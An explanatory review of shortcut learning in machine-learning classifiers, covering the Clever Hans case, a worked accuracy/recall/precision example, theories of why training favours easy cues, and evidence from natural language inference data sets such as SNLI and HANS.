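# Shortcut learning: why classifiers and reward models miss members of a category that lack the obvious cue

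## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from the category it stands for?

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model that should recognise a category relies instead on an easy sign that usually accompanies it. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model trained on them can score well by detecting grass, but it fails when the cow stands on a beach. Similar failures occur in models that read X-rays, sort text or grade chatbots' answers. Researchers discuss them under several names, including spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities behind these names mostly cite their own work, although they share the same goal.

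The usual setting is supervised learning. A developer collects examples, attaches the right answer (the label) to each, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Before training, the developer randomly sets aside some examples as a test set, and after training scores the model on them. Because the split is random, the test set resembles the training set, including any accidental patterns from how the developer gathered the data. For example, if the cows in the training set stand on grass, the cows in the test set will too.

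The algorithm receives the labels without the reasons for them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe this gap in terms of functions. The developer wants a true function, such as one that outputs "cow" for any picture of a cow and "camel" for any picture of a camel, but cannot write it down. Training searches for an approximation that agrees with the true function on the examples. Infinitely many functions do, including one that sorts the pictures by whether the background is pasture or desert, and the developer has only limited control over which one training finds.

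The *category* is the set of cases that the designer wants the model to recognise, as determined by a definition or careful human judgement. The *defining property* is what makes a case a member. A *cue* is an easily detected feature that members often have but that doesn't make them members, such as the grass in photos of cows. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue. It scores well on data like the training set but fails on members that lack the cue and on non-members that have it. A cow on a beach is a *member without the cue*.

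Papers on image recognition also use the term *core features* for features that carry the defining property, such as an otter's fur in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) or a dog's limbs in *Salient ImageNet* (2021). Core features match the category a little less closely than the defining property does, since a photograph of a dog with its legs cropped out still shows a dog.

A category can also be abstract. A *reward model* learns, usually from people's comparisons of answers, to score another model's outputs. Its category is something like "good answers", and identifying what makes an answer good is much harder than identifying a cow.

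### Rules that pass the test and rules that do what the designer meant

Most later work relies on the definition of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. In its toy example, each image shows a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

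Some rules for telling stars from moons fail even on the training images. "Call it a star if any pixel is white" is one, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules get every training image right but fail on new images from the same source because they rely on peculiarities of the training examples, which is called overfitting. At least three rules get the new images right as well. A model can go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three work on a test set that repeats the arrangement of the training set, so separating them requires *out-of-distribution* data, which differ from the training set in some systematic way. The pixel-count rule fails when sizes are randomised, and the location rule fails when stars appear in the moons' corners. Only the shape rule, which is the one people have in mind, works in both cases.

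Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on these images. It did very well on new images with the old arrangement but dropped to random guessing once location no longer matched the label, so it had learned to classify by location. They add that nothing in the training data distinguished the intended rule from the shortcut, which seems right, since both rules give the same answer on every training image. The type of model also matters. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same detectors at every position in an image. In general, which feature a model relies on depends on how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data (its predictivity) and how easily the model can extract and use it (its availability).

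Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule is the intended one lies "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang take this point much further. They reviewed 287 papers and recorded why each treated a correlation as spurious. The reasons were that the correlation does not generalise to new data (about 44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is not one a human would use (18%), and some papers gave several. Only 4% used a causal definition, the usual one in statistics. One of Bell and Wang's examples is a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The angler counts as irrelevant background because ImageNet has a label for tench but none for anglers.

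Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users want. If so, no statistic computed from the training set alone can show that a rule is a shortcut, because somebody has to say what the category is. Once the designer has said it, whether a given rule departs from the category is still a factual question that one can test.

### Clever Hans

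The best-known historical case is that of Hans, a horse whose owner, the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, spent years teaching him to read, count and calculate. Hans gave his answers by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of experts looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then reported, in *Clever Hans*, experiments that compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it.

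When Hans had to read numerals from cards, he was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the result. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

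Hans had learned to use a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned slightly forward, and the horse began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner involuntarily jerked his head up a little, and the horse stopped. Pfungst found that a person who made these movements on purpose could get any answer he wanted.

In the terms above, the right number is the category and the head jerk is the cue. Every ordinary performance was a test that resembled the training, because von Osten and his guests knew the answers to their own questions. "Tap until the head moves" passes all such tests. (Had von Osten set out to breed a reader of tiny human movements, the same rule would have been the intended one, and Hans a complete success.)

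Pfungst's first blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could say whether Hans had peeked, and he was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted these as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse didn't need visual signs. A test that removes the cue only some of the time can still mistake success through the shortcut for the ability being tested.

### A worked example with 2,000 cases

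Suppose a data set contains 1,000 members of a category and 1,000 non-members. The cue is present in 900 of the members and 50 of the non-members. A model has learned the rule "flag the case if the cue is present".

The model flags 950 cases, 900 of them correctly, and passes over 1,050, of which 950 are indeed non-members. Its *accuracy*, the share of all cases that it gets right, is (900 + 950) / 2,000, or 92.5%. Two other standard measures, which Google defines in its material for developers, look at members and flags separately. *Recall* is the share of true members that the model flags:

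recall = members flagged / all members = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true members:

precision = members flagged / all cases flagged = 900 / 950 = 94.7%

The model's 100 misses are exactly the 100 members without the cue, though its overall figures look like those of a decent classifier that fails on some hard cases. A classifier that missed a random tenth of the members would have the same 90% recall but would find about 90 of those 100, so overall recall cannot distinguish the two.

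The difference shows when the mix of cases changes. The table keeps the rule fixed and varies only how often the cue occurs.

| Where the cue occurs | Members missed | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 members, 50 non-members (as in training) | 100 | 50 | 92.5% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 500 members, 50 non-members | 500 | 50 | 72.5% | 50% | 90.9% |
| 900 members, 500 non-members | 100 | 500 | 70% | 90% | 64.3% |

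In the second row, only half the members carry the cue when the model is in use. Recall falls to 50% and accuracy to 72.5%, but precision barely changes, so someone who checks the model by reviewing the cases it flagged would notice very little. In the third row, more non-members carry the cue, and precision drops while recall stays the same.

### Two errors that can occur separately

A shortcut can therefore miss members that lack the cue and flag non-members that have it. Geirhos and colleagues give an example of each error, in which one model fails to recognise a cow on a beach and another labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

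A model can make either of these errors without the other. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) provides notation for telling the cases apart. Let *C* be the set of images that contain the object and *S* the set of images that contain the cue. The designer wants the model to flag *C*. A model that has learned only the cue flags *S*, so it makes both errors, missing images of the object that lack the cue and flagging images that contain only the cue. The paper also describes a milder condition, a "spurious class extension", in which the model has learned both the object and the cue and flags any image that contains either. Such a model makes only the second error. In the paper's main example, four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds when no hummingbird was present.

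In the 2,000-case example, a model of this kind would find all 1,000 members and wrongly flag 50 non-members, for an accuracy of 97.5%. A model that instead requires both the object and the cue would flag no non-members but would miss the same 100 members as the pure shortcut.

A feeder is visible in only about 15% of the training images of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. A rule based only on feeders would miss most hummingbirds, yet a feeder by itself was enough to trigger the label. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a fault like this need not lower the test score, because ordinary test sets contain few feeders without birds.

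### Label noise, overfitting and sensible use of a cue

*Label noise* means that some of the labels are wrong. ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", and Neuhaus and colleagues set such cases aside as a separate problem. In the 2,000-case example every label is correct, so relabelling would change nothing. The two problems overlap when the labelling mistakes correlate with the cue. If hurried labellers rely on the grass and mark beach cows as "no cow", the shortcut matches the labels better than the intended rule does, and it will also score higher on a test set with the same mistakes.

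Overfitting is easier to confuse with a shortcut. In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut still works on new data from the same source, while an overfitted rule does not. Delzer and Bender note that one model can do both. When few members lack the cue, the model can memorise them one by one and use the shortcut for everything else. In the example, 150 items are exceptions to the cue rule: 100 members without the cue and 50 non-members with it. A model that memorised all 150 would score 100% on the training set and about 92.5% on a fresh sample. Someone who saw only the training score could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to handle exceptions.

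The hardest distinction to draw is between a shortcut and the sensible use of evidence, because cues are informative. In the example, a case with the cue has a 94.7% chance of being a member, and a case without it has a chance of 100 / 1,050, or about 9.5%. If a picture is too blurred to show the animal, it is right to guess from the grass. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people use context too, recognising objects faster in familiar surroundings, but that their judgements suffer much less than a network's when the surroundings are missing.

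A model has learned a shortcut if evidence of the defining property can't outweigh the cue. Suppose the odds that a case without the cue belongs to the category are 100 to 950. If the model then detects evidence of the defining property that is 100 times as likely in a member as in a non-member, the odds rise to 10,000 to 950, or a probability of about 91%. A model that weighs its evidence properly would flag this case despite the missing cue, but a model with a shortcut would miss it.

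Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviewers who happen to like pizza. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, as "amazing" does, but replacing "pizza" with another noun leaves the sentence's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Counting how often each word appears with each label cannot distinguish these two correlations. That requires some knowledge of what the words do, and Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of spuriousness must rely on such knowledge.

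Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to measure a word's effect on the label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a case that lacks both the feature and the label would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity because it often decides the sentiment in combination with other words, but low sufficiency because it doesn't determine the sentiment alone. A model that ignored "not" would perform worse. Joshi and colleagues see the mistake as predicting a negative review whenever "not" appears, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

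Their formal definition calls a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, but they concede that nearly every feature of language might then qualify, which makes the definition too broad for identifying shortcuts. The word "not" is better thought of as a part of the defining property that the model has mistaken for the whole. For a cue in the narrower sense, like the grass or the director's name, one can build a *counterfactual pair*, which is two inputs that share the defining property but differ in the cue, such as the same cow on grass and on sand. If the cow is plainly visible in both and the model's answer changes, the model is using the grass as a shortcut.

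## Why does training favour an easy cue over the defining property?

In the toy example with stars and moons, a model could predict the training labels from either shape or location. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Some of those models may rely on the defining property and others on a cue.

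A simple example comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately, however many counts are collected. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10, so both pairs fit the early counts equally well. Yet the standard equations give a peak of about 15% of the population infected at once for the first pair and 30% for the second. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues more generally that low training error cannot guarantee good results on other kinds of data, and that developers have to add information about the task.

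Sometimes the training data do force a model to use the shortcut. Doctors may draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin classifier that relied heavily on such ink. If the doctors knew something the photograph doesn't show, the ink improves the predictions, so even the best possible model for the training data will use it. A clear photograph of a cow, by contrast, contains everything needed to recognise the cow without the grass.

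Retraining can distinguish these situations. If the data force a fault, every model trained on them should show it to the same degree, but if the data leave the choice open, the fault should vary between models that differ only in the seed, which sets the random numbers used in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

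A test with the language model BERT is more directly related to shortcuts. The researchers trained five copies from scratch, then trained each one further, 20 separate times, to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The grammar of the test sentences determines the answer, but a model can also use the gender that people associate with a profession as a cue. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. Their reliance on the cue, which the researchers measured as a correlation with the actual share of women in each profession, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

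Even the lowest of these figures is well above zero. The seed changed how much a model relied on the cue, but all 100 models relied on it. If training simply picked at random among equally good rules, some models would probably have ignored the cue, so the tie alone cannot explain the result.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied why training favours some features over others. They built artificial data sets so that they could vary a feature's predictivity and availability independently.

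Each case has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: *z*ₛ for the shortcut feature and *z*꜀ for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is the best guess at the label, and it is right with probability

ρ = Φ(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This ρ is the feature's predictivity. The core feature always has ρ = 0.9, which requires μ of about 1.28. In one of the main tests the shortcut has ρ = 0.85, or μ of about 1.04. Within each class the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

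The model never receives the two numbers themselves. The generator multiplies each by an *amplification* α, writes it along its own random direction **w** in a space of 100 dimensions, and adds the results:

**x** = αₛ*z*ₛ**w**ₛ + α꜀*z*꜀**w**꜀

An amplification ratio αₛ/α꜀ of 64 makes the shortcut 64 times as large in the input but no more informative. The generator can also change a feature's availability by *nesting* it, or passing it through one or more layers of a random network, which a model then has to undo to recover the feature.

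Amplification would not affect the best possible classifier's predictions, because the classifier could divide it out. With predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, this classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. It would be right about 90.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 90% it would get from the core feature alone.

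To see which feature a trained model uses, Hermann and colleagues feed it 900 probes that cover all combinations of the two numbers evenly. With the model's decision ŷ coded as 0 or 1, and *n* probes,

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(*z*꜀)| )

A model that follows only the shortcut scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. Since some use of the shortcut is justified, they subtract the score of the optimal classifier:

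shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The standard model was a network with eight layers. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. At a predictivity of 0.85 and a ratio of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers.

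Most networks put a nonlinear function between layers, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. With both predictivities at 0.9 and a ratio of 32, networks with nonlinear functions were more biased than otherwise identical networks without them. Linear models were close to unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a clear bias. As expected, networks also relied more on the less deeply nested feature.

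Hermann and colleagues then turned the two numbers into images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying one of the features. The square, which carried the core feature, covered 400 pixels, while the circle covered between one and five times as many. As the circle grew, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, became more biased towards it. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even where the circle's colour was less reliable than the square's. This may be one reason classifiers so often rely on the background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the object does.

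### How size turns into speed

Amplification matters during training because a larger feature produces faster learning. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show this. Suppose that both features always match the label, but the shortcut has four times the amplitude, so *x*ₛ = 4*y* and *x*꜀ = *y*. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Its margin, which is positive when the answer is right and larger when the model is more confident, is

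*m* = 4*w*ₛ + *w*꜀

Both weights start at zero. For every case, the error signal that drives learning is

*g* = 1 / (1 + exp(*m*))

which is also the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. A small training step of size ε adds 4ε*g* to *w*ₛ and ε*g* to *w*꜀. The margin then multiplies *w*ₛ by 4 again, so the shortcut's contribution to the output grows by 16ε*g* and the core feature's by ε*g*. Four times the amplitude gives 16 times the speed.

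The error signal starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.047 by the time the margin reaches 3, which leaves little to train either feature. At that point the shortcut contributes 2.82 to the margin and the core feature 0.18. Without the shortcut, the same core feature would have contributed 0.56 after the same amount of training, so the shortcut reduced its contribution by about two thirds.

For a member without the cue, such as a cow on sand, the shortcut feature points to the wrong label. The margin is then 0.18 − 2.82, or about −2.65, and the model gives the right label a probability of only 7%.

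This does not yet determine the final model. If the training data contain cases like the cow on sand, further training will lower the weight on the cue, because each of those cases now has an error signal of about 0.93, some twenty times that of an ordinary case. In the Gaussian data of Hermann and colleagues, neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so exceptions are common and a linear model has a single best setting of its weights. Multiplying a feature by 64 divides its best weight by 64. Differences in learning speed therefore affect how the model reaches the best setting but not what that setting is, which fits the finding that linear models were nearly unbiased.

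The easy cue's early lead can still become permanent if the training data contains no exceptions or if the model is nonlinear. Without exceptions, the weights in the example above keep their ratio of 4 to 1 however long training lasts.

### What a nonlinear layer changes

For nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues give a mathematical argument based on the *neural tangent kernel*. Training a very wide network closely resembles a simpler procedure that predicts the label of a new input by comparing it with the training inputs under a fixed measure of similarity (the kernel). In a linear network, this similarity is the dot product of the two inputs, while in a ReLU network it depends on their lengths and, nonlinearly, on the angle between them.

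The argument asks how much a network's predictions shift when one feature becomes slightly larger or smaller. For two-layer linear networks, both features turn out to matter equally at every level of amplification. In the corresponding ReLU networks, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²

where *a* is a feature's amplification and μ is the class mean that determines its predictivity. The network is thus more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut would need only about 1.24 times the amplification of the core feature to come out ahead.

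Hermann and colleagues conclude that nonlinear networks inevitably have a shortcut bias. Their experiments support this more strongly than their theorem does. The theorem shows the direction of the bias but shows little about its size, since the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. It also assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class, and it replaces the true kernel with a quadratic approximation.

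### Simple features

Amplitude cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also neglect features that are just as large as the ones they use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers had often praised this tendency as the reason networks generalise well, usually without defining "simple". Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. The boundary needs one piece if one class has values above zero and the other has values below, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

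If a network with one hidden layer is trained on data in which a linear feature and a three-band feature each predict the label perfectly, it provably ends up using essentially only the linear one. This holds even if the classes lie much closer together on the linear feature than on the banded one.

Training favours the linear feature because the network can start learning it from the first steps. In the three-band feature, cases with the values −1 and +1 belong to one class and cases with the value 0 to the other. Early in training, the weight updates from −1 and +1 cancel out and cases at 0 produce none, so the weights on this feature stay roughly where they were. By contrast, every case moves the weights on the linear feature in the same direction. By the time the network could have combined its units to form the bands, learning the linear feature will already have removed most of the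 error.

They found the same thing in larger networks. One data set had a single linear feature and 49 five-band features, all perfectly predictive. Shuffling the linear feature between cases reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 banded features made no difference. Networks of the same kind trained without the linear feature learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy. In a version with images, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Four well-known image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

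In one test, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of the seven-band features predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the training cases that the simple feature got wrong, which was apparently easier than learning the bands.

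It is less clear how far this carries over to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut. If one group of cases is more complex for the model than another, the model may perform worse on it for that reason alone, so a classifier could miss some members of a category because they are complex.

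### Starved features and memorised exceptions

Three other explanations start from the loss function and the way training reduces it. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened to the core feature in the logistic example. A strong feature reduces the error quickly, which leaves too little error signal for weaker features to develop. The paper analyses networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which with two classes is the loss in the logistic example. Hermann and colleagues object that the theory's measure of a feature's "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. Their networks still showed a bias when trained with squared error, so the bias does not require cross-entropy, though squared error also shrinks as the outputs approach their targets.

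*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) identifies two reasons, geometric skew and statistical skew, why a model would use a cue even when the core feature always predicts the correct label and the training data contain exceptions to the cue.

*Geometric skew* arises because a model can memorise the exceptions. When a linear model can fit all its training cases, logistic regression gradually approaches the largest-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1. Suppose that, across 200 training cases, the core feature has amplitude 1 and is always right, while the cue has amplitude 4 and is right in 190 cases. Each case also has an incidental detail of amplitude 10 that no other case shares, such as the exact pattern of clouds.

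Using only the core feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum of the squared weights is 1. The best solution reduces that sum to 0.30. In that solution, the core feature contributes 0.30 to the margin of an ordinary case, the cue 0.61 and the incidental detail 0.09. For each of the ten exceptions, the cue subtracts 0.61, and a memorised detail compensates by adding 1.31. All 200 cases have a margin of exactly 1, and training accuracy is perfect. A new exception has no memorised detail, so its margin is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, and the model misclassifies it.

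The model does this because it can easily memorise ten exceptions. With 1,000 cases and the same 5% of exceptions, there are 50 to memorise. The core feature then contributes more than the cue (0.66 against 0.30), so the model classifies new exceptions correctly. If the cases had no incidental details, the model could not memorise anything and would have to ignore the cue altogether. Hermann's Gaussian inputs contained only the two features, so geometric skew could not occur in those tests, and the linear models' good results are not evidence against it.

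*Statistical skew* concerns time. Suppose again that the core feature is always right and the cue is right in 95% of cases, but that the model cannot memorise. Let *c* and *s* be what the two features contribute to the margin of an ordinary case. Ordinary cases push the cue's weight up, and exceptions push it down. Once *c* is fairly large, the pushes balance when

exp(2*s*) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

which gives *s* of about 1.47. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. For the cue to shrink from about half of the core feature's contribution to a tenth, *c* has to rise from 3 to about 15, and that takes roughly exp(12), or 160,000, times as long. In theory the cue's relative influence disappears, but nobody trains for that long.

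In *Don't Blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also study a core feature that is always right, and they attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large margins itself. They therefore propose loss functions that favour equal margins over large ones. In the example with 200 cases, a new ordinary case gets a margin of 0.91 and a new exception gets −0.31, whereas a model that used only the core feature would give both the same margin.

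These explanations overlap but imply different remedies. The table compares them for a data set in which the core feature always matches the label and the cue usually does.

| Explanation | Would longer training help? | Would more cases with the same share of exceptions help? | What should bring the core feature back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Not if the simple feature has already displaced the complex one | Not reliably | Removing the simple feature or making it harder to use |
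| Gradient starvation | Very little | No | Keeping the error signal alive, for example by penalising very confident outputs |
| Geometric skew | No | Yes | More exceptions, or less room to memorise them |
| Statistical skew | Yes, but extremely slowly | No | A larger share of exceptions |
| Margin preference | No | Yes, if memorising them becomes costly | A loss that favours equal margins |

Simplicity bias and the margin account seem to contradict each other, but both could be right because they use different measures of the margin. Shah and colleagues stress that a network with the largest possible margin would use all the features, and that trained networks don't. Puli and colleagues say that maximising the margin causes shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues measure how far an input has to move before the decision changes, while Puli and colleagues compare the model's output with the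 size of its weights. The two measures are equivalent in a linear model but can differ widely in a nonlinear network.

No single explanation covers all the results. Amplitude alone cannot explain Shah's results with banded features, and simplicity alone cannot explain why a larger circle, which is no simpler than a small one, changes a classifier's behaviour. It seems more likely that several things make a feature available, and that the data then determine whether its early advantage lasts.

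### Evidence from 2026 and from pretrained models

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) track how two features compete during training. They trained a network to sort coloured handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Colour matched the label in 90% of the images. It also accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the pixels, compared with 16.6% for the low–high distinction, so it was the more available feature.

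The network learned colour quickly, and the digits became dominant only later. This confirms that networks learn an available cue sooner, but it also shows that the cue learned first need not remain dominant. The result probably differs from Shah's because of the data. Most of Shah's data sets contained no exceptions to the shortcut, so nothing in them could correct it. In the one where the simple feature sometimes failed, the alternative was a set of seven-band features that were very hard for networks to learn. In the colour experiment, the colour was misleading in one image in ten, and a small network can learn digits easily.

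Li and colleagues also make the new claim that, under their assumptions, training settles on the shortcut when it computes each step from the whole data set (full-batch) and on the core feature when it computes each step from a small random sample (mini-batch). They model the training cases as players in an evolutionary game, where each case can favour either feature and is rewarded for the choice that lowers its own loss. A possible explanation for the result is that ordinary cases always outnumber the exceptions in the full data set, but the mix varies between small samples.

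The evidence for this is thin so far. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. In the experiment, mini-batch training reached 98.1% on the test set and full-batch training 97.1%, but the test set had the same mix of colours as the training set. Colour alone would have given about 90%, so both networks must have learned a good deal about digits, and the one-point gap doesn't show how well either classifies exceptions. Plots of the networks' internal gradients do separate by colour after full-batch training and by digit after mini-batch training. However, Shah and colleagues tuned batch size, among other settings, and their networks still used none of the banded features.

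They also prove that whenever a model makes some errors and a core feature exists, some shortcut feature exists too. This is weak evidence that shortcuts are widespread, because the proof uses the model's own answers as the shortcut feature. The result therefore covers any imperfect model, including one whose errors have nothing to do with an easy cue.

For large pretrained models, the evidence is older and less direct. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image test with a network pretrained on 300 million images and found that this pretraining had not determined how the finished model would behave on altered images. The network was more accurate throughout, but the accuracy of 30 copies that differed only in the final stage of training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 points on the ordinary test.

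Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Making the background smaller, noisier or less detailed made the model rely more on the bird, as it did in networks trained from scratch. They report that pretraining helped somewhat. The final layer of a frozen network is itself a linear model, but its inputs are features that the earlier layers have already amplified or muted.

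In the BERT experiment, reliance on gender differed systematically between the five pretraining runs, even though each of the 20 models from a run had its own seed for the later training. Part of what makes a cue available was therefore in place before the developer supplied any labels. Li and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which large language models still used shortcuts specific to particular data sets. This is evidence that scale has not removed the problem, but it does not show which of the mechanisms above is responsible. The experiments that separate those mechanisms used small networks or data in which the researchers knew every feature, and nobody knows every feature of the text that a language model trains on.

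## Which members of a category do trained classifiers miss?

In most experiments that isolate a shortcut, the researchers planted the cue themselves. In data collected for practical use, the cue usually comes from how people gathered or labelled the examples, often without anyone noticing. This has happened with sentence inference, hate speech, chest X-rays and the detection of false statements by language models. In each case the classifier does badly on an identifiable group of members. A missing cue is one possible reason, but a model can also miss a group because it is rare, hard to recognise or unreliably labelled.

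### Sentence inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). For SNLI, a large data set for this task, crowd workers each received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers' habits often revealed the label, and called such patterns *annotation artefacts*. For a contradiction, many workers negated something or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a vaguer one, such as "dog" with "animal", or left out a number. Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged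 these habits, since their sample premise described two dogs running through a field and their sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors. In the finished data set, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

A simple text classifier that never saw the premise got 67% of SNLI's test labels right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar data set with more varied texts, it got about 53%, compared with 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work in which classifiers of this kind did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference data sets.

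Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into "Easy" ones, which the classifier got right without the premise, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy pairs and 72.7% on its Hard pairs. A model that used only the artefacts would have failed almost all the Hard pairs, so the three models must have used the premise as well. The paper's conclusion that such models rely heavily on the artefacts may therefore be a little too strong. But the models' errors were concentrated among pairs without the usual signs, such as contradictions that contain no negation.

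Another cue is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. With three classes of equal size, such a hypothesis is an entailment about 96% of the time.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models had learned to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. Of the 392,702 pairs in MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 had a premise that contained every word of the hypothesis and entailed it, and 261 had a premise that contained every word but did not entail it. In 133 of those 261, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. That leaves 128 pairs that could teach it that word order matters.

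The HANS test set contains 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them. For example, a premise in which the actor paid the doctor does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect on pairs where the hypothesis follows, but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set and 0% on HANS pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

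When used to detect entailment, these models produce false positives on claims that reuse the source's words but don't follow from it. A developer who used them to flag claims that do *not* follow from a source would have a recall problem instead, because the models would miss these unsupported claims.

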